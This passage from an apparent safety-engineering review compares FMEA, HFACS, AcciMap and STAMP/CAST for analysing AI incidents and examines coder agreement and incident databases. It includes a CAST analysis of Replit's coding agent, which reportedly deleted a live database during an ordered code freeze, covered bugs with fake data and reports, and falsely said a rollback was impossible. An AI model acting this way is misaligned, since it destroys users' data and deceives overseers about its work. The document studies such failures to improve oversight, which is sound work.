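A team can avoid this problem by treating the whole model as one component, as Mercolli and colleagues do, or by listing what the product does for its users. One of the practitioners suggested the functions "to log food, to inform users" for a food-tracking product. Either approach makes the analysis possible but leaves the entries for causes vague. If an entry says "The model is not robust", a hospital has a reason to add checks, but the developer still doesn't know what to repair.

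Some failures come from unexpected interactions between components and can't be assigned to any one of them. Shefa and Topcu conclude that FMEA is poorly suited to these failures. Microsoft's session contamination is an example, because no single step triggers a safety control and someone has to examine the whole session to detect the attack. A team could list "contaminated session" as a failure mode of the entire process, as Microsoft did, but Microsoft added it after a year of attacks had shown the need.

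Mercolli and colleagues combine FMEA with a fault tree, one of the methods Stanton used on the Tempe crash. A fault tree works back from the harm, so it can show combinations of failures that a row-by-row analysis would miss, if the analyst thinks to include them. Rismani and colleagues also introduced the practitioners to STPA, which is used to find unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. Many liked that it starts with the people who could be harmed, but they knew it less well than FMEA and wanted concrete evidence that it worked before trying it.

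## AcciMap and STAMP as alternatives to layered categories

Much like FMEA, HFACS has trouble with accidents that no single component caused. The list of categories a coder assigns makes the accident look like a chain of separate failures, even if every part worked as specified.

Suppose a company runs two software agents. One deletes files that nobody has opened for 90 days, to save storage space. The other stores signed contracts, which the company must keep for seven years and which hardly anyone opens. After three months, the cleanup agent deletes the contracts. Both agents followed their instructions, and each set of instructions was sensible by itself. An HFACS coder could record a weak operational process, since nobody compared the two sets, but that code would fit many other accidents. It wouldn't show that the cleanup agent had no information about which files the company had to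 keep.

### AcciMap's levels and arrows

AcciMap, which rated best in Stanton's comparison of eight methods, has levels too, but it also records how causes connect. The analyst writes each decision, event or condition in a box on one of six levels, then draws an arrow from each box to whatever it helped cause. An arrow can skip levels or stay within one, and several arrows can lead to the same box.

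The next table applies this to the invented case of the discharge letter, in which a patient kept taking a blood thinner that the hospital had stopped.

| Level | Box | Arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Government | No law makes developers warn hospitals about model changes | The hospital doesn't know that the model has changed |
| Regulators and industry bodies | Nothing found | |
| Company management | The developer retires the old model early | The tool's builder has two weeks to switch |
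| | The hospital raises its discharge target | The doctor has less time for each letter |
| Technical and operational management | The data supplier skips a check on its records | The new model often lists stopped drugs as current |
| | The builder switches models without a retest | The faulty model reaches the hospital |
| Events and people's actions | The doctor signs the letter without noticing the error | The patient keeps taking the drug and has a bleed |
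| Equipment and surroundings | The tool puts the stopped drug in the letter | The doctor has an error to catch |

One AcciMap diagram can include all four companies, whereas HFACS would need a linked chart for each. But AcciMap gives the analyst little help in identifying what belongs in the diagram. If the data supplier didn't appear in the hospital's records, nothing in the method would prompt the analyst to ask about it.

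### The control loop in STAMP

STAMP, which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, gives the analyst more guidance about where to look. It treats safety as keeping a system within limits called safety constraints, such as "the company must not lose records it has to keep". An accident means that some constraint was not adequately enforced, whether or not any component failed.

Control works through a loop with four parts. In the example of the deleted contracts, they are:

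- **Controller:** the cleanup agent.
- **Control action:** its command to delete a file.
- **Controlled process:** the company's file storage.
- **Feedback:** the date when someone last opened each file.

A controller also has a process model, which is its representation of what it controls. The cleanup agent's process model equated "unopened" with "unneeded", and the agent received no feedback that could correct this. A controller can also be a person or a team, and one control loop can govern another. For example, a manager controls the cleanup agent through its settings and may see only a monthly report on how much space it saved. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* notes that an AI system can therefore be both a controller and something that people control.

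STPA applies this model before an accident. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. They then draw the control structure and check every control action against four types of unsafe control action.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example from the cleanup agent |
|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | It leaves customers' data in place after the legal deadline for deletion |
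| An action creates a hazard | It deletes a contract that the company must keep |
| An action comes too early, too late or out of order | It deletes a file before the nightly backup has copied it |
| An action stops too soon or goes on too long | It keeps deleting after a manager cancels the job |

Finally, analysts work out why a controller might take each unsafe action, and why a safe command might not have its intended effect. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) lists causes other than broken parts: conflicts between controllers, errors in human decisions, social and organizational factors, and design defects. The clash between Uber's software and Volvo's brakes in the Tempe car is an example of the first.

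### A CAST analysis of the Replit deletion

CAST uses the same loops to explain a past accident. The investigator identifies the loss and the constraint that failed, draws the control structure, and asks what each controller did, what it believed and why that made sense at the time. The investigator waits until after these steps to look for weaknesses in the whole structure and recommend changes.

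The July 2025 deletion of a SaaStr database by Replit's coding agent is a good test because SaaStr published its own account. SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app by describing it to the agent in plain language. After nine days, the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to change any code without permission. After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

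The constraint was that nothing should change the live data without a person's approval. The analysis in the next table is original and relies on public accounts.

| Controller | What it controlled | Unsafe control action | What it believed | Its feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | The database | Ran destructive commands during a freeze on changes | Unclear; it later wrote that it had "panicked" | Database queries that returned nothing |
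| Lemkin | The agent | Relied on written orders to enforce the freeze | That test data and live data were in separate databases | Mostly the agent's own reports, some of them false |
| Lemkin | The recovery | Nearly gave up on the rollback | That the deletion was permanent | The agent, which had no access to Replit's recovery documentation |
| Replit | The agent's permissions | Let the agent reach live data during development | Not public | Not public |

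Two weaknesses are easier to see in the loops than in a list. The freeze was an instruction to the agent, which had direct access to the database, so the freeze worked only if the agent obeyed it. Lemkin also relied on the agent to report on its own work. By Lemkin's account, the agent had already covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports. Its statement to him about the rollback was also false.

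An HFACS coder could defensibly record the deletion as a violation or a decision error, the shared database as part of the technological environment, and Lemkin's reliance on written orders as inadequate supervision. But these would be separate entries, and coding the deletion as a violation suggests that the main remedy is a more obedient agent, whereas the loops suggest adding a barrier that works even if the agent disobeys.

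Replit chose mostly that kind of remedy. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollbacks and a mode for planning with the agent without risking code (Fortune, 2025). Replit also gave the agent access to its internal documentation, according to SaaStr. Replit's current documentation says that the editor uses a development database and the published app uses a different one. This separation protects the live data whatever the agent does. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze, and on July 20, two days after Lemkin reported the deletion, the agent violated another freeze.

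SaaStr's account lists the shared database, the unenforceable freeze, the agent's false statements, its missing documentation and the lack of a planning mode. SaaStr apparently found all five without drawing a control loop, so CAST doesn't deserve much credit for them. CAST adds more at the next level up, where the table has gaps. An investigator would want to know whether users had complained to Replit about the shared database, and what Replit did about it. The Stack reports that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the investigator could also ask what Replit knew about how reliably those models follow an order to stop.

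The evidence is thin even for the lower levels. Lemkin didn't publish the full prompts. The agent claimed to have destroyed "months of work" on a nine-day project, so its explanation that it panicked deserves little weight. SaaStr says it gave eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, but The Register quotes Lemkin on the eleven warnings just after describing his complaint that the agent had invented 4,000 people, so they may have been about invented data instead. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* warns that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of AI incidents. A control diagram can make guesses look like findings unless the analyst labels them as guesses.

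The Stack is less sympathetic to Lemkin, pointing out that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback would also undo database changes. CAST investigators would ask why Lemkin believed the agent, not who was at fault. Plausible reasons are that it was the platform's own assistant and that Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding". But courts and insurers need to assign responsibility. *AUDITA* (2026) therefore proposes a certified record of what AI agents did, which could help investigators do a blame-free analysis and lawyers work out how much each party contributed.

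### STPA for frontier AI

Companies that build the most advanced models could use STPA before anything goes wrong. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that these companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops, expert discussions and forecasts but no systematic way of finding hazards. As a demonstration, Mylius applied STPA to an AI company that uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research. Mylius identified technical, human and organizational causes, including some that were not explicit in an earlier safety argument for the same scenario.

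This shows that STPA can find such causes, but the comparison is weak because the earlier argument was a sketch that didn't aim to be complete. Mylius also concedes that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If that estimate is right, the results justified the effort, but the pilot did not compare them with what another method would have found in the same time. Mylius recommends that AI companies run a small trial in which one or two people analyze a single threat, track their hours and compare the results with those of the company's current process.

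A company that has done an STPA can investigate an accident faster, because CAST uses the same kind of control diagram. Investigators have applied CAST to the Boeing 737 MAX, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis.

Kroll and colleagues are less sure that STAMP will carry over to AI. They ask whether its tools need to change for systems that developers specify through examples instead of procedures. The cleanup agent's process model was a written rule, so an analyst could read it and spot the mistake. But a learned system may have no such rule, and the analyst would have to infer its process model from its behavior. Kroll and colleagues also warn that the more detailed an analysis is, the more easily people may treat passing it as proof of safety.

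*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* tries to adapt STPA by adding AI-specific prompts for each part of the control loop. It covers only a simple control structure and leaves systems with several AI agents, or with AI that modifies its own training, for later work.

### STPA and HFACS combined for ships

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine STPA and HFACS in *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships*, a study of ships that people on shore can control while a small crew stays on board. They argue that STPA identifies unsafe interactions and HFACS explains the human and organizational reasons for them.

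One study began with an ordinary STPA, carried out with the help of five experts. It then treated each unsafe control action by a person as an unsafe act and looked for its causes on the three higher HFACS levels. In its example, an operator is too late in giving a command to avoid a collision. The precondition is a cluttered display that overloads the operator with information. The supervisory failures are poor simulator training and too little monitoring of workload, and the organizational cause is a policy that favors throughput over control-room design and fatigue management.

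The full analysis produced 27 unsafe control actions, 13 by the operator and 14 by the ship's systems, and 42 causal factors.

| Source of the causal factors | Number |
|---|---|
| STPA of the operator's actions | 16 |
| HFACS: preconditions | 6 |
| HFACS: unsafe supervision | 1 |
| HFACS: organizational influences | 1 |
| STPA of the ship's systems | 18 |

HFACS contributed eight of the 42 factors. Only two, inadequate oversight of the operator and unfair or unclear division of tasks, came from the levels that were supposed to be its strength, and both are general. The other six are preconditions, one of which, an insecure or unstable network, is hardly a human factor. The worked example is much richer than the final list, so the method may be able to produce more than it did in this study.

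STPA also probably does not need HFACS to find organizational causes. Mylius found some without HFACS, including conflicting goals and security staff who lacked the authority to order a shutdown. HFACS probably helps more as a reminder to look for such causes.

The study's most important choice for AI was to apply HFACS only to the human operator. Zhang and colleagues describe the ship's systems as largely insulated from psychological and organizational influences, so they list "defective algorithms" as a cause without linking it to a supervisor or company, even though somebody must have tested and approved the algorithm. The combination might have revealed more about learned systems if they had also traced the 14 unsafe actions by the ship's systems through the upper HFACS levels.

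The study has no accident data. Zhang and colleagues name the operator's condition, unclear task allocation and damage to the control interface as the factors most often behind high-risk actions, but "most often" describes their own causal chains, not events at sea.

### An experiment on coverage and time

Practitioners whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed wanted concrete evidence before they would try STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) provide some in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 engineering and computing students into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-warning system. The students had two hours of training in each technique and up to two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

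| Technique | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70.0% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 63.3% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 40.0% | 88 minutes |

The students reported 36 percent more requirements with STPA than with FMEA, but took 23 percent longer. The difference in effectiveness was statistically significant (p = 0.021), as was the larger difference between STPA and fault trees (p = 0.001). The students found the three techniques about equally easy to understand and use.

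So the extra time seems to have helped, at least for beginners. But each average comes from only three group reports. The shares in the first results column of the table also add up to exactly 100 percent, which suggests that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured each technique's share of the pooled results. Nobody had a complete list of the real dangers, so the students using STPA could have missed many of them and still scored highest. A long list may also contain more trivial requirements.

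The experiment involved conventional software, and the students were looking for future problems. It therefore offers no direct evidence about learned systems, or about whether CAST explains accidents better than HFACS.

### What fixed categories make possible

The best argument for HFACS is that it lets people count causes across many accidents, which is hard to do with AcciMaps or CAST diagrams. The AI Incident Database includes a report that another coding agent, Claude Code, deleted production data belonging to DataTalks.Club. A separate diagram would explain each deletion, but to find out whether such deletions are becoming more common, or how often a shared database was involved, analysts have to label the same cause the same way every time.

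*Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (Mylius, 2024), a four-week course project, used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports, with the aim of combining these causes across many incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a later tool that sorted the whole AI Incident Database into fixed categories of risk and harm.

Sorting incidents into categories can reveal trends that no collection of diagrams could show. In MIT's incident tracker, about half of all reported incidents are labeled "intentionally caused", and only 2 percent happened before a system's release. Between 2021 and 2025, the share that MIT attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell, while the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose.

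However, trends in shares are easy to misread. If such robustness failures rose from 40 of 100 reports to 60 of 300, their share would halve while their number grew by half. Fixed categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a technology-based classification from before today's language models, and that revising the categories breaks comparisons over time. The upper levels of HFACS may stay usable for longer because they don't depend on the technology.

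STPA also has fixed categories, which makes the choice less stark. Its four types of unsafe control action and the parts of its control loop apply to any system. A database could record that Replit's agent took a hazardous action, that the user's process model was wrong and that the feedback came from the agent itself. Coders could then count how often people relied on an AI system's own reports to supervise it, which no HFACS category captures.

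These labels would still provide little information about management, so a database would need to add HFACS's upper levels or something similar. It would also need staff to analyze incidents. A full CAST analysis of every incident would be too slow for a large database, but investigators could reserve it for the most serious ones and code the findings in the same fields used for other incidents.

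## Whether coders agree and whether the evidence reaches every level

Counting causes across incidents is useful only if two coders would give the same incident the same labels. Researchers have tested this more often for HFACS than for most other systems, and their results range from almost perfect agreement to agreement on about one cause in three. Training, the number of categories and the way researchers measure agreement explain much of the difference.

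### Why 90 percent agreement can be poor

The simplest measure is the percentage of decisions on which two coders agree, but it is misleading for rare categories. Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and each marks "supervisory violation" in six, but they both mark it in only one. They still agree on 90% of the decisions, because neither marks it in 89 of the incidents.

| | Second coder marks it | Second coder does not | Total |
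|---|---|---|---|
| First coder marks it | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| First coder does not | 5 | 89 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 1 + 89 = 90 incidents, or 90 percent. But in 89 of those they agree only that the category is absent, and two people who each marked six incidents at random would agree almost as often. Both would mark a given incident 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36 percent of the time, and neither would mark it 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36 percent of the time, so they would agree by chance 88.72 percent of the time.

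Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the coders' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a widely used scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial, so 0.11 is very low. The coders' totals would not reveal this disagreement, because each coder would report six supervisory violations.

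Kappa also has a weakness, because a few cases can change it a lot when a category is rare. If the two coders had applied the category to three of the same incidents, their agreement would have risen only to 94 percent, but kappa would have jumped to 0.47. Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, stopped using Cohen's kappa for individual categories because it was sometimes negative when agreement was very high. Publishing the table of counts along with kappa is therefore safest.

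### From four levels to 19 categories

Ergai recruited 125 safety professionals from two-day HFACS courses to sort 95 causes from real accident reports in several industries, with five causes for each of the 19 categories. On average, two coders chose the same level for 84.8 percent of the causes and the same category for 68.7 percent. Kappa, in a version for more than two coders, was 0.79 for levels and 0.67 for categories.

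| Level | Kappa for the level | Lowest category | Highest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | 0.82 | Decision error, 0.46 | Routine violation, 0.76 |
| Preconditions | 0.80 | Adverse physiological state, 0.63 | Physical environment, 0.82 |
| Unsafe supervision | 0.73 | Planned inappropriate operations, 0.49 | Failure to correct a known problem, 0.82 |
| Organizational influences | 0.80 | Resource management, 0.62 | Organizational climate, 0.80 |

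Supervision was the least reliable level, and three of its four categories had kappas below 0.55. Decision error, which seemed to suit learned systems better than the other kinds of error, was the least reliable category. When some coders repeated the task two weeks later, they matched their own earlier choices for decision errors only 63 percent of the time. Different coders also placed one cause on different levels, with 40 percent calling it a decision error, 22 percent a supervisory violation and 14 percent an exceptional violation.

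These figures are probably close to the best that HFACS coders can achieve. The coders had just finished their training, and they were given each cause as a separate statement, so they didn't have to find it in a report. Using five causes per category kept chance agreement at about 5 percent, which avoids the problem with rare categories, but real accident data are much less balanced. Shappell was on Ergai's dissertation committee, and both of HFACS's developers co-wrote the journal version (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016).

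Other results vary much more. Ergai summarizes several studies from the development of HFACS and an independent study by Li and Harris. Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues used HFACS in heart operating rooms in *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*. The least favorable results come from Australian military air traffic control. Olsen and Shorrock published the first of these in 2010, using an Australian Defence Force version of HFACS. Olsen then tested both controllers and human factors specialists in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011).

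| Study | Coders | What they coded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies during development | Three | Military aviation accidents | Kappa of 0.65 to 0.70 at first, 0.93 to 0.95 later |
| Developers' largest study | Five | Over 6,000 causes from 2,500 general aviation accidents | Average kappa of 0.72 |
| Li and Harris | Two | 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force | Kappa of 0.44 to 0.83, depending on the category |
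| Cohen and colleagues | Three | Observations at two hospital systems | Kappa of 0.64 at both |
| Olsen and Shorrock | 11 controllers | Two incident reports | 40% on categories, 20% on finer codes |
| Olsen's later study | Four controllers | 14 incident reports | 65% on levels, 36% on categories |
| Olsen's later study | Three specialists | The same 14 reports | 56% on levels, 35% on categories |

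The table mixes kappas and percentages, but this doesn't exaggerate the gap, because kappa is never higher than the percentage of agreement it is calculated from. Olsen's later study also gave coders causes that the researcher had already identified, so having to find them can't explain the low scores. Training might explain them, because Olsen's participants taught themselves from a workbook, whereas Ergai's took a two-day course. General expertise didn't seem to help, since the specialists did no better than the controllers.

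### The dispute over fine codes

Agreement falls further when coders choose specific codes within the categories. In *HFACS with an additional level of granularity* (O'Connor, 2008), 123 naval aviators coded a real mishap as part of their training as safety officers. They used an early Department of Defense version of HFACS with 147 codes. An airplane mishap was coded by 58 of them and a helicopter mishap by 65.

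In the airplane mishap, at least half of the aviators chose each of seven codes, but none met O'Connor's standard for agreement. Of the codes that most aviators rejected, 72 percent met it. As in the kappa example, the aviators agreed mainly on which codes did not apply. Exactly half of the aviators chose "caution/warning ignored", the kind of code that could also divide coders in the invented belly landing. In the helicopter mishap, two experts selected 26 codes, and the aviators agreed with them significantly more often than chance on only nine of them.

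Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed 14 papers in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2015) and concluded that coders agreed more when they had more training and when the original HFACS had been changed less. Burnham (2017), of the Air Force Safety Center, objected that the review had labeled three studies of the fine codes "reliable", including O'Connor's, because of high overall scores that came from coders rejecting codes that clearly didn't apply. By Burnham's count, five of the six studies that specifically tested agreement between coders had found HFACS unreliable. Burnham added that the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground mishaps in October 2015 because the military version was unreliable.

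Shappell replied that the fine codes "are not HFACS" and that cutting their number would have been wiser than abandoning the framework. O'Connor's own results show that Burnham is right about the overall scores. Still, as Shappell argues, poor agreement on 147 codes doesn't prove that coders can't use 19 categories. But Olsen's later study found poor agreement on the categories themselves, which Shappell has to attribute to the coders' lack of training.

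In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system* (2010), O'Connor, Walliser and Philips sensibly recommend testing a coding system with the people who will use it before adopting it widely. People who code AI incidents may have to find the causes in a news story and fit them to categories written for aircrews, possibly without a training course. Their level of agreement would probably be closer to Olsen's results than to Ergai's.

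### Better agreement with CAST than with AcciMap

Alternatives to HFACS have the same problem. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) had 30 safety practitioners analyze the Tempe crash with AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and AcciNet, a newer method based on a network of tasks. They repeated the analyses four weeks later. The study tested whether different people agreed by comparing the second analyses of ten experienced participants.

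Participants worked from causes they were given and did not have to find any themselves. For AcciMap, they placed each of 37 causes on a level and drew arrows between them. For CAST, they received 17 causes and a finished control diagram, matched each cause to a part of the diagram, and classified it as a type of control or feedback failure.

| Measure | AcciMap | STAMP-CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
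| Share of one analyst's choices that another also made (median) | 42% | 57% | 42% |
| Correlation between different analysts (median) | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between one analyst's two attempts (mean) | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The correlations reflect both what analysts chose and what they left out, and a value of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Different analysts agreed clearly more often when they used CAST, but no method reached the study's standard of 80 percent for shared choices.

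Analysts using AcciMap agreed least about its arrows. They typically agreed on 57 percent of their choices when placing causes on levels, but on only 27 percent when drawing the arrows. This is a serious problem because the arrows are AcciMap's main advantage over a list of categories. The study also cites earlier work in which three teams used AcciMap in healthcare and drew 15, 21 and 31 links.

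CAST's lead may be partly due to the shorter list and the ready-made diagram. According to the study, agreement would have been worse if participants had drawn their own diagrams or investigated the crash themselves. The study didn't include HFACS, so the results don't show whether CAST is more reliable than HFACS.

### When an upper level is empty

Coders can agree perfectly and still miss a cause that nobody reported. Public records of AI incidents come mostly from news stories and other disclosures, which rarely include who approved a system or what managers knew. If a coder finds no supervisory failure in such a record, the supervision may have been good, or the journalist may not have asked about supervision.

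This happens in other industries too. Ergai notes that investigators often don't examine supervision and the organization, so most accident reports contain few causes at those levels. A 2008 study of Norwegian offshore accidents, cited by Ergai, found the opposite, with organizational factors in 74 percent of the accidents and unsafe acts in only 4 percent. Such a large difference suggests that the results depend partly on what investigators look for, though oil companies may also have different problems from airlines.

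Suppose a database has 100 incidents, and its sources discuss supervision in only ten. Coders find a supervisory failure in four of the ten. If they code the other 90 as "no failure", they will report a rate of 4 percent, but the rate among the incidents with evidence is 40 percent. The 40 percent may be too high, because journalists are more likely to write about managers when they suspect them. Coders should therefore record "no information" separately from "investigated and ruled out", and publish both counts.

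The AI Incident Database's failure-cause scheme deals with part of this problem by marking each label as "known", meaning annotators are nearly certain that it applies, or "potential", meaning they have above-average confidence. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* describes how annotators choose the labels. They first identify the system's goal, such as translation, which is usually clear from the reports. They then infer the likely technology and technical causes from earlier incidents with the same goal and from expert knowledge. They link each label to a passage in the reports and explain their reasoning.

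In the first 41 incidents, 49 percent of the labels were known and 51 percent potential. These figures appear to include labels for goals, which are nearly always known, so the known share for causes alone is probably lower. If annotators use past translation failures to guess the cause of a new one, the same guess can recur across records and look like a pattern. Counts of causes should therefore separate known from potential ones. The scheme covers only technical causes, so even a complete set of labels wouldn't fill the upper levels of HFACS.

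### What the Agent Incident Registry requires

The Agent Incident Registry from Kumar and colleagues, which covers events disclosed up to early September 2026, has stricter rules for evidence. Each record must have:

- at least one source that the curators could open, with an exact quotation that establishes the event or vulnerability
- a permanent identifier
- a label for whether a real party suffered harm or someone only demonstrated that harm was possible
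- a label for who or what acted, such as the agent itself or a person relying on its output
- a label for how the event became public
- an explicit "unknown" for anything the source doesn't establish

Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. They kept another 52 leads out of the registry because none had a source they could open. A quotation proves only that a source made a claim, and 30 of the records rely on secondary reporting.

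In the registry, 390 of the 487 records list whether safeguards worked as unknown, because the sources don't include that information. The main fields describe the agent, the path to the incident and the response. They don't cover supervision or company decisions, so an HFACS coder would have to go back to the sources for those.

One curator made or settled the original labels, and a second person checked every record. Because the second person could see the existing labels, Kumar and colleagues don't report a figure for agreement.

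Even the evidence about an agent's own errors may become harder to get. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### What EU rules ask about causes

Regulators can demand information that journalists can't get. Sidhu and colleagues describe the EU's requirements as they stood in mid-2026. Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets deadlines for notifying authorities of a serious incident:

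| Type of serious incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The European Commission has published templates for these reports. Sidhu and colleagues describe them as drafts, so the wording may change. On causes, the company at first reports only what went wrong with the system and the likely cause, then gives the definitive root causes in a final report. This order makes sense because a serious investigation takes more than two days.

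But a company could answer such open questions by describing a technical fault and never mention the decision to launch. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance can produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows. The OECD's proposed reporting framework is more specific. It distinguishes direct causes from contributing factors and has categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. As Sidhu and colleagues describe them, neither set of questions follows the four levels of HFACS, so a regulator would probably have to ask about supervision separately.

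The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires harm. A near miss such as EchoLeak might therefore never lead to a report.

### Why counts are not rates

A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of tasks an agent performed, and incident databases don't have one. They also miss an unknown share of failures. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, one coding agent has twice as many reports as another but is much safer.

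| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in the database | 40 | 20 |
| Share of failures that anyone reports | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 |
| Actual failures | 400 | 1,000 |
| Tasks performed | 10 million | 1 million |
| Failures per million tasks | 40 | 1,000 |

Agent B fails 25 times as often as Agent A. Its users might report less because they work for companies that keep failures private, while Agent A's users post theirs online.

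The same problem affects comparisons within a database. Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 8 percent of the registry's records on AI assistants and 54 percent of those on fully autonomous agents, counting only generative AI systems that acted themselves. Much of this gap seems to come from how the incidents were disclosed. Researchers who demonstrated or disclosed a weakness, usually before it hurt anyone, supplied 76 of the 83 assistant records but only 26 of the 59 on autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole registry so that each group had the same mix of disclosure types, the shares were 42 percent for assistants and 45 percent for fully autonomous agents. These are still shares of registry records, so they don't measure the risk of using an agent.

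A few active publishers can also change the share of these records that involve real harm. Across all four degrees of autonomy, that share was 24 percent. It rose to 31 percent without the records from one independent research site, and to 40 percent without the ten largest sources.

Aviation has the same limitation. NASA warns that reports to its voluntary system, which supplied the 200 drone reports discussed earlier, can't show how often events happen or establish a stable trend. The reports can still show that a kind of failure exists and suggest what to test for.

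To estimate rates, companies would need to count tasks as well as failures, and keep looking for failures in the same way. Their own monitoring would miss some failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38 percent of the incidents.
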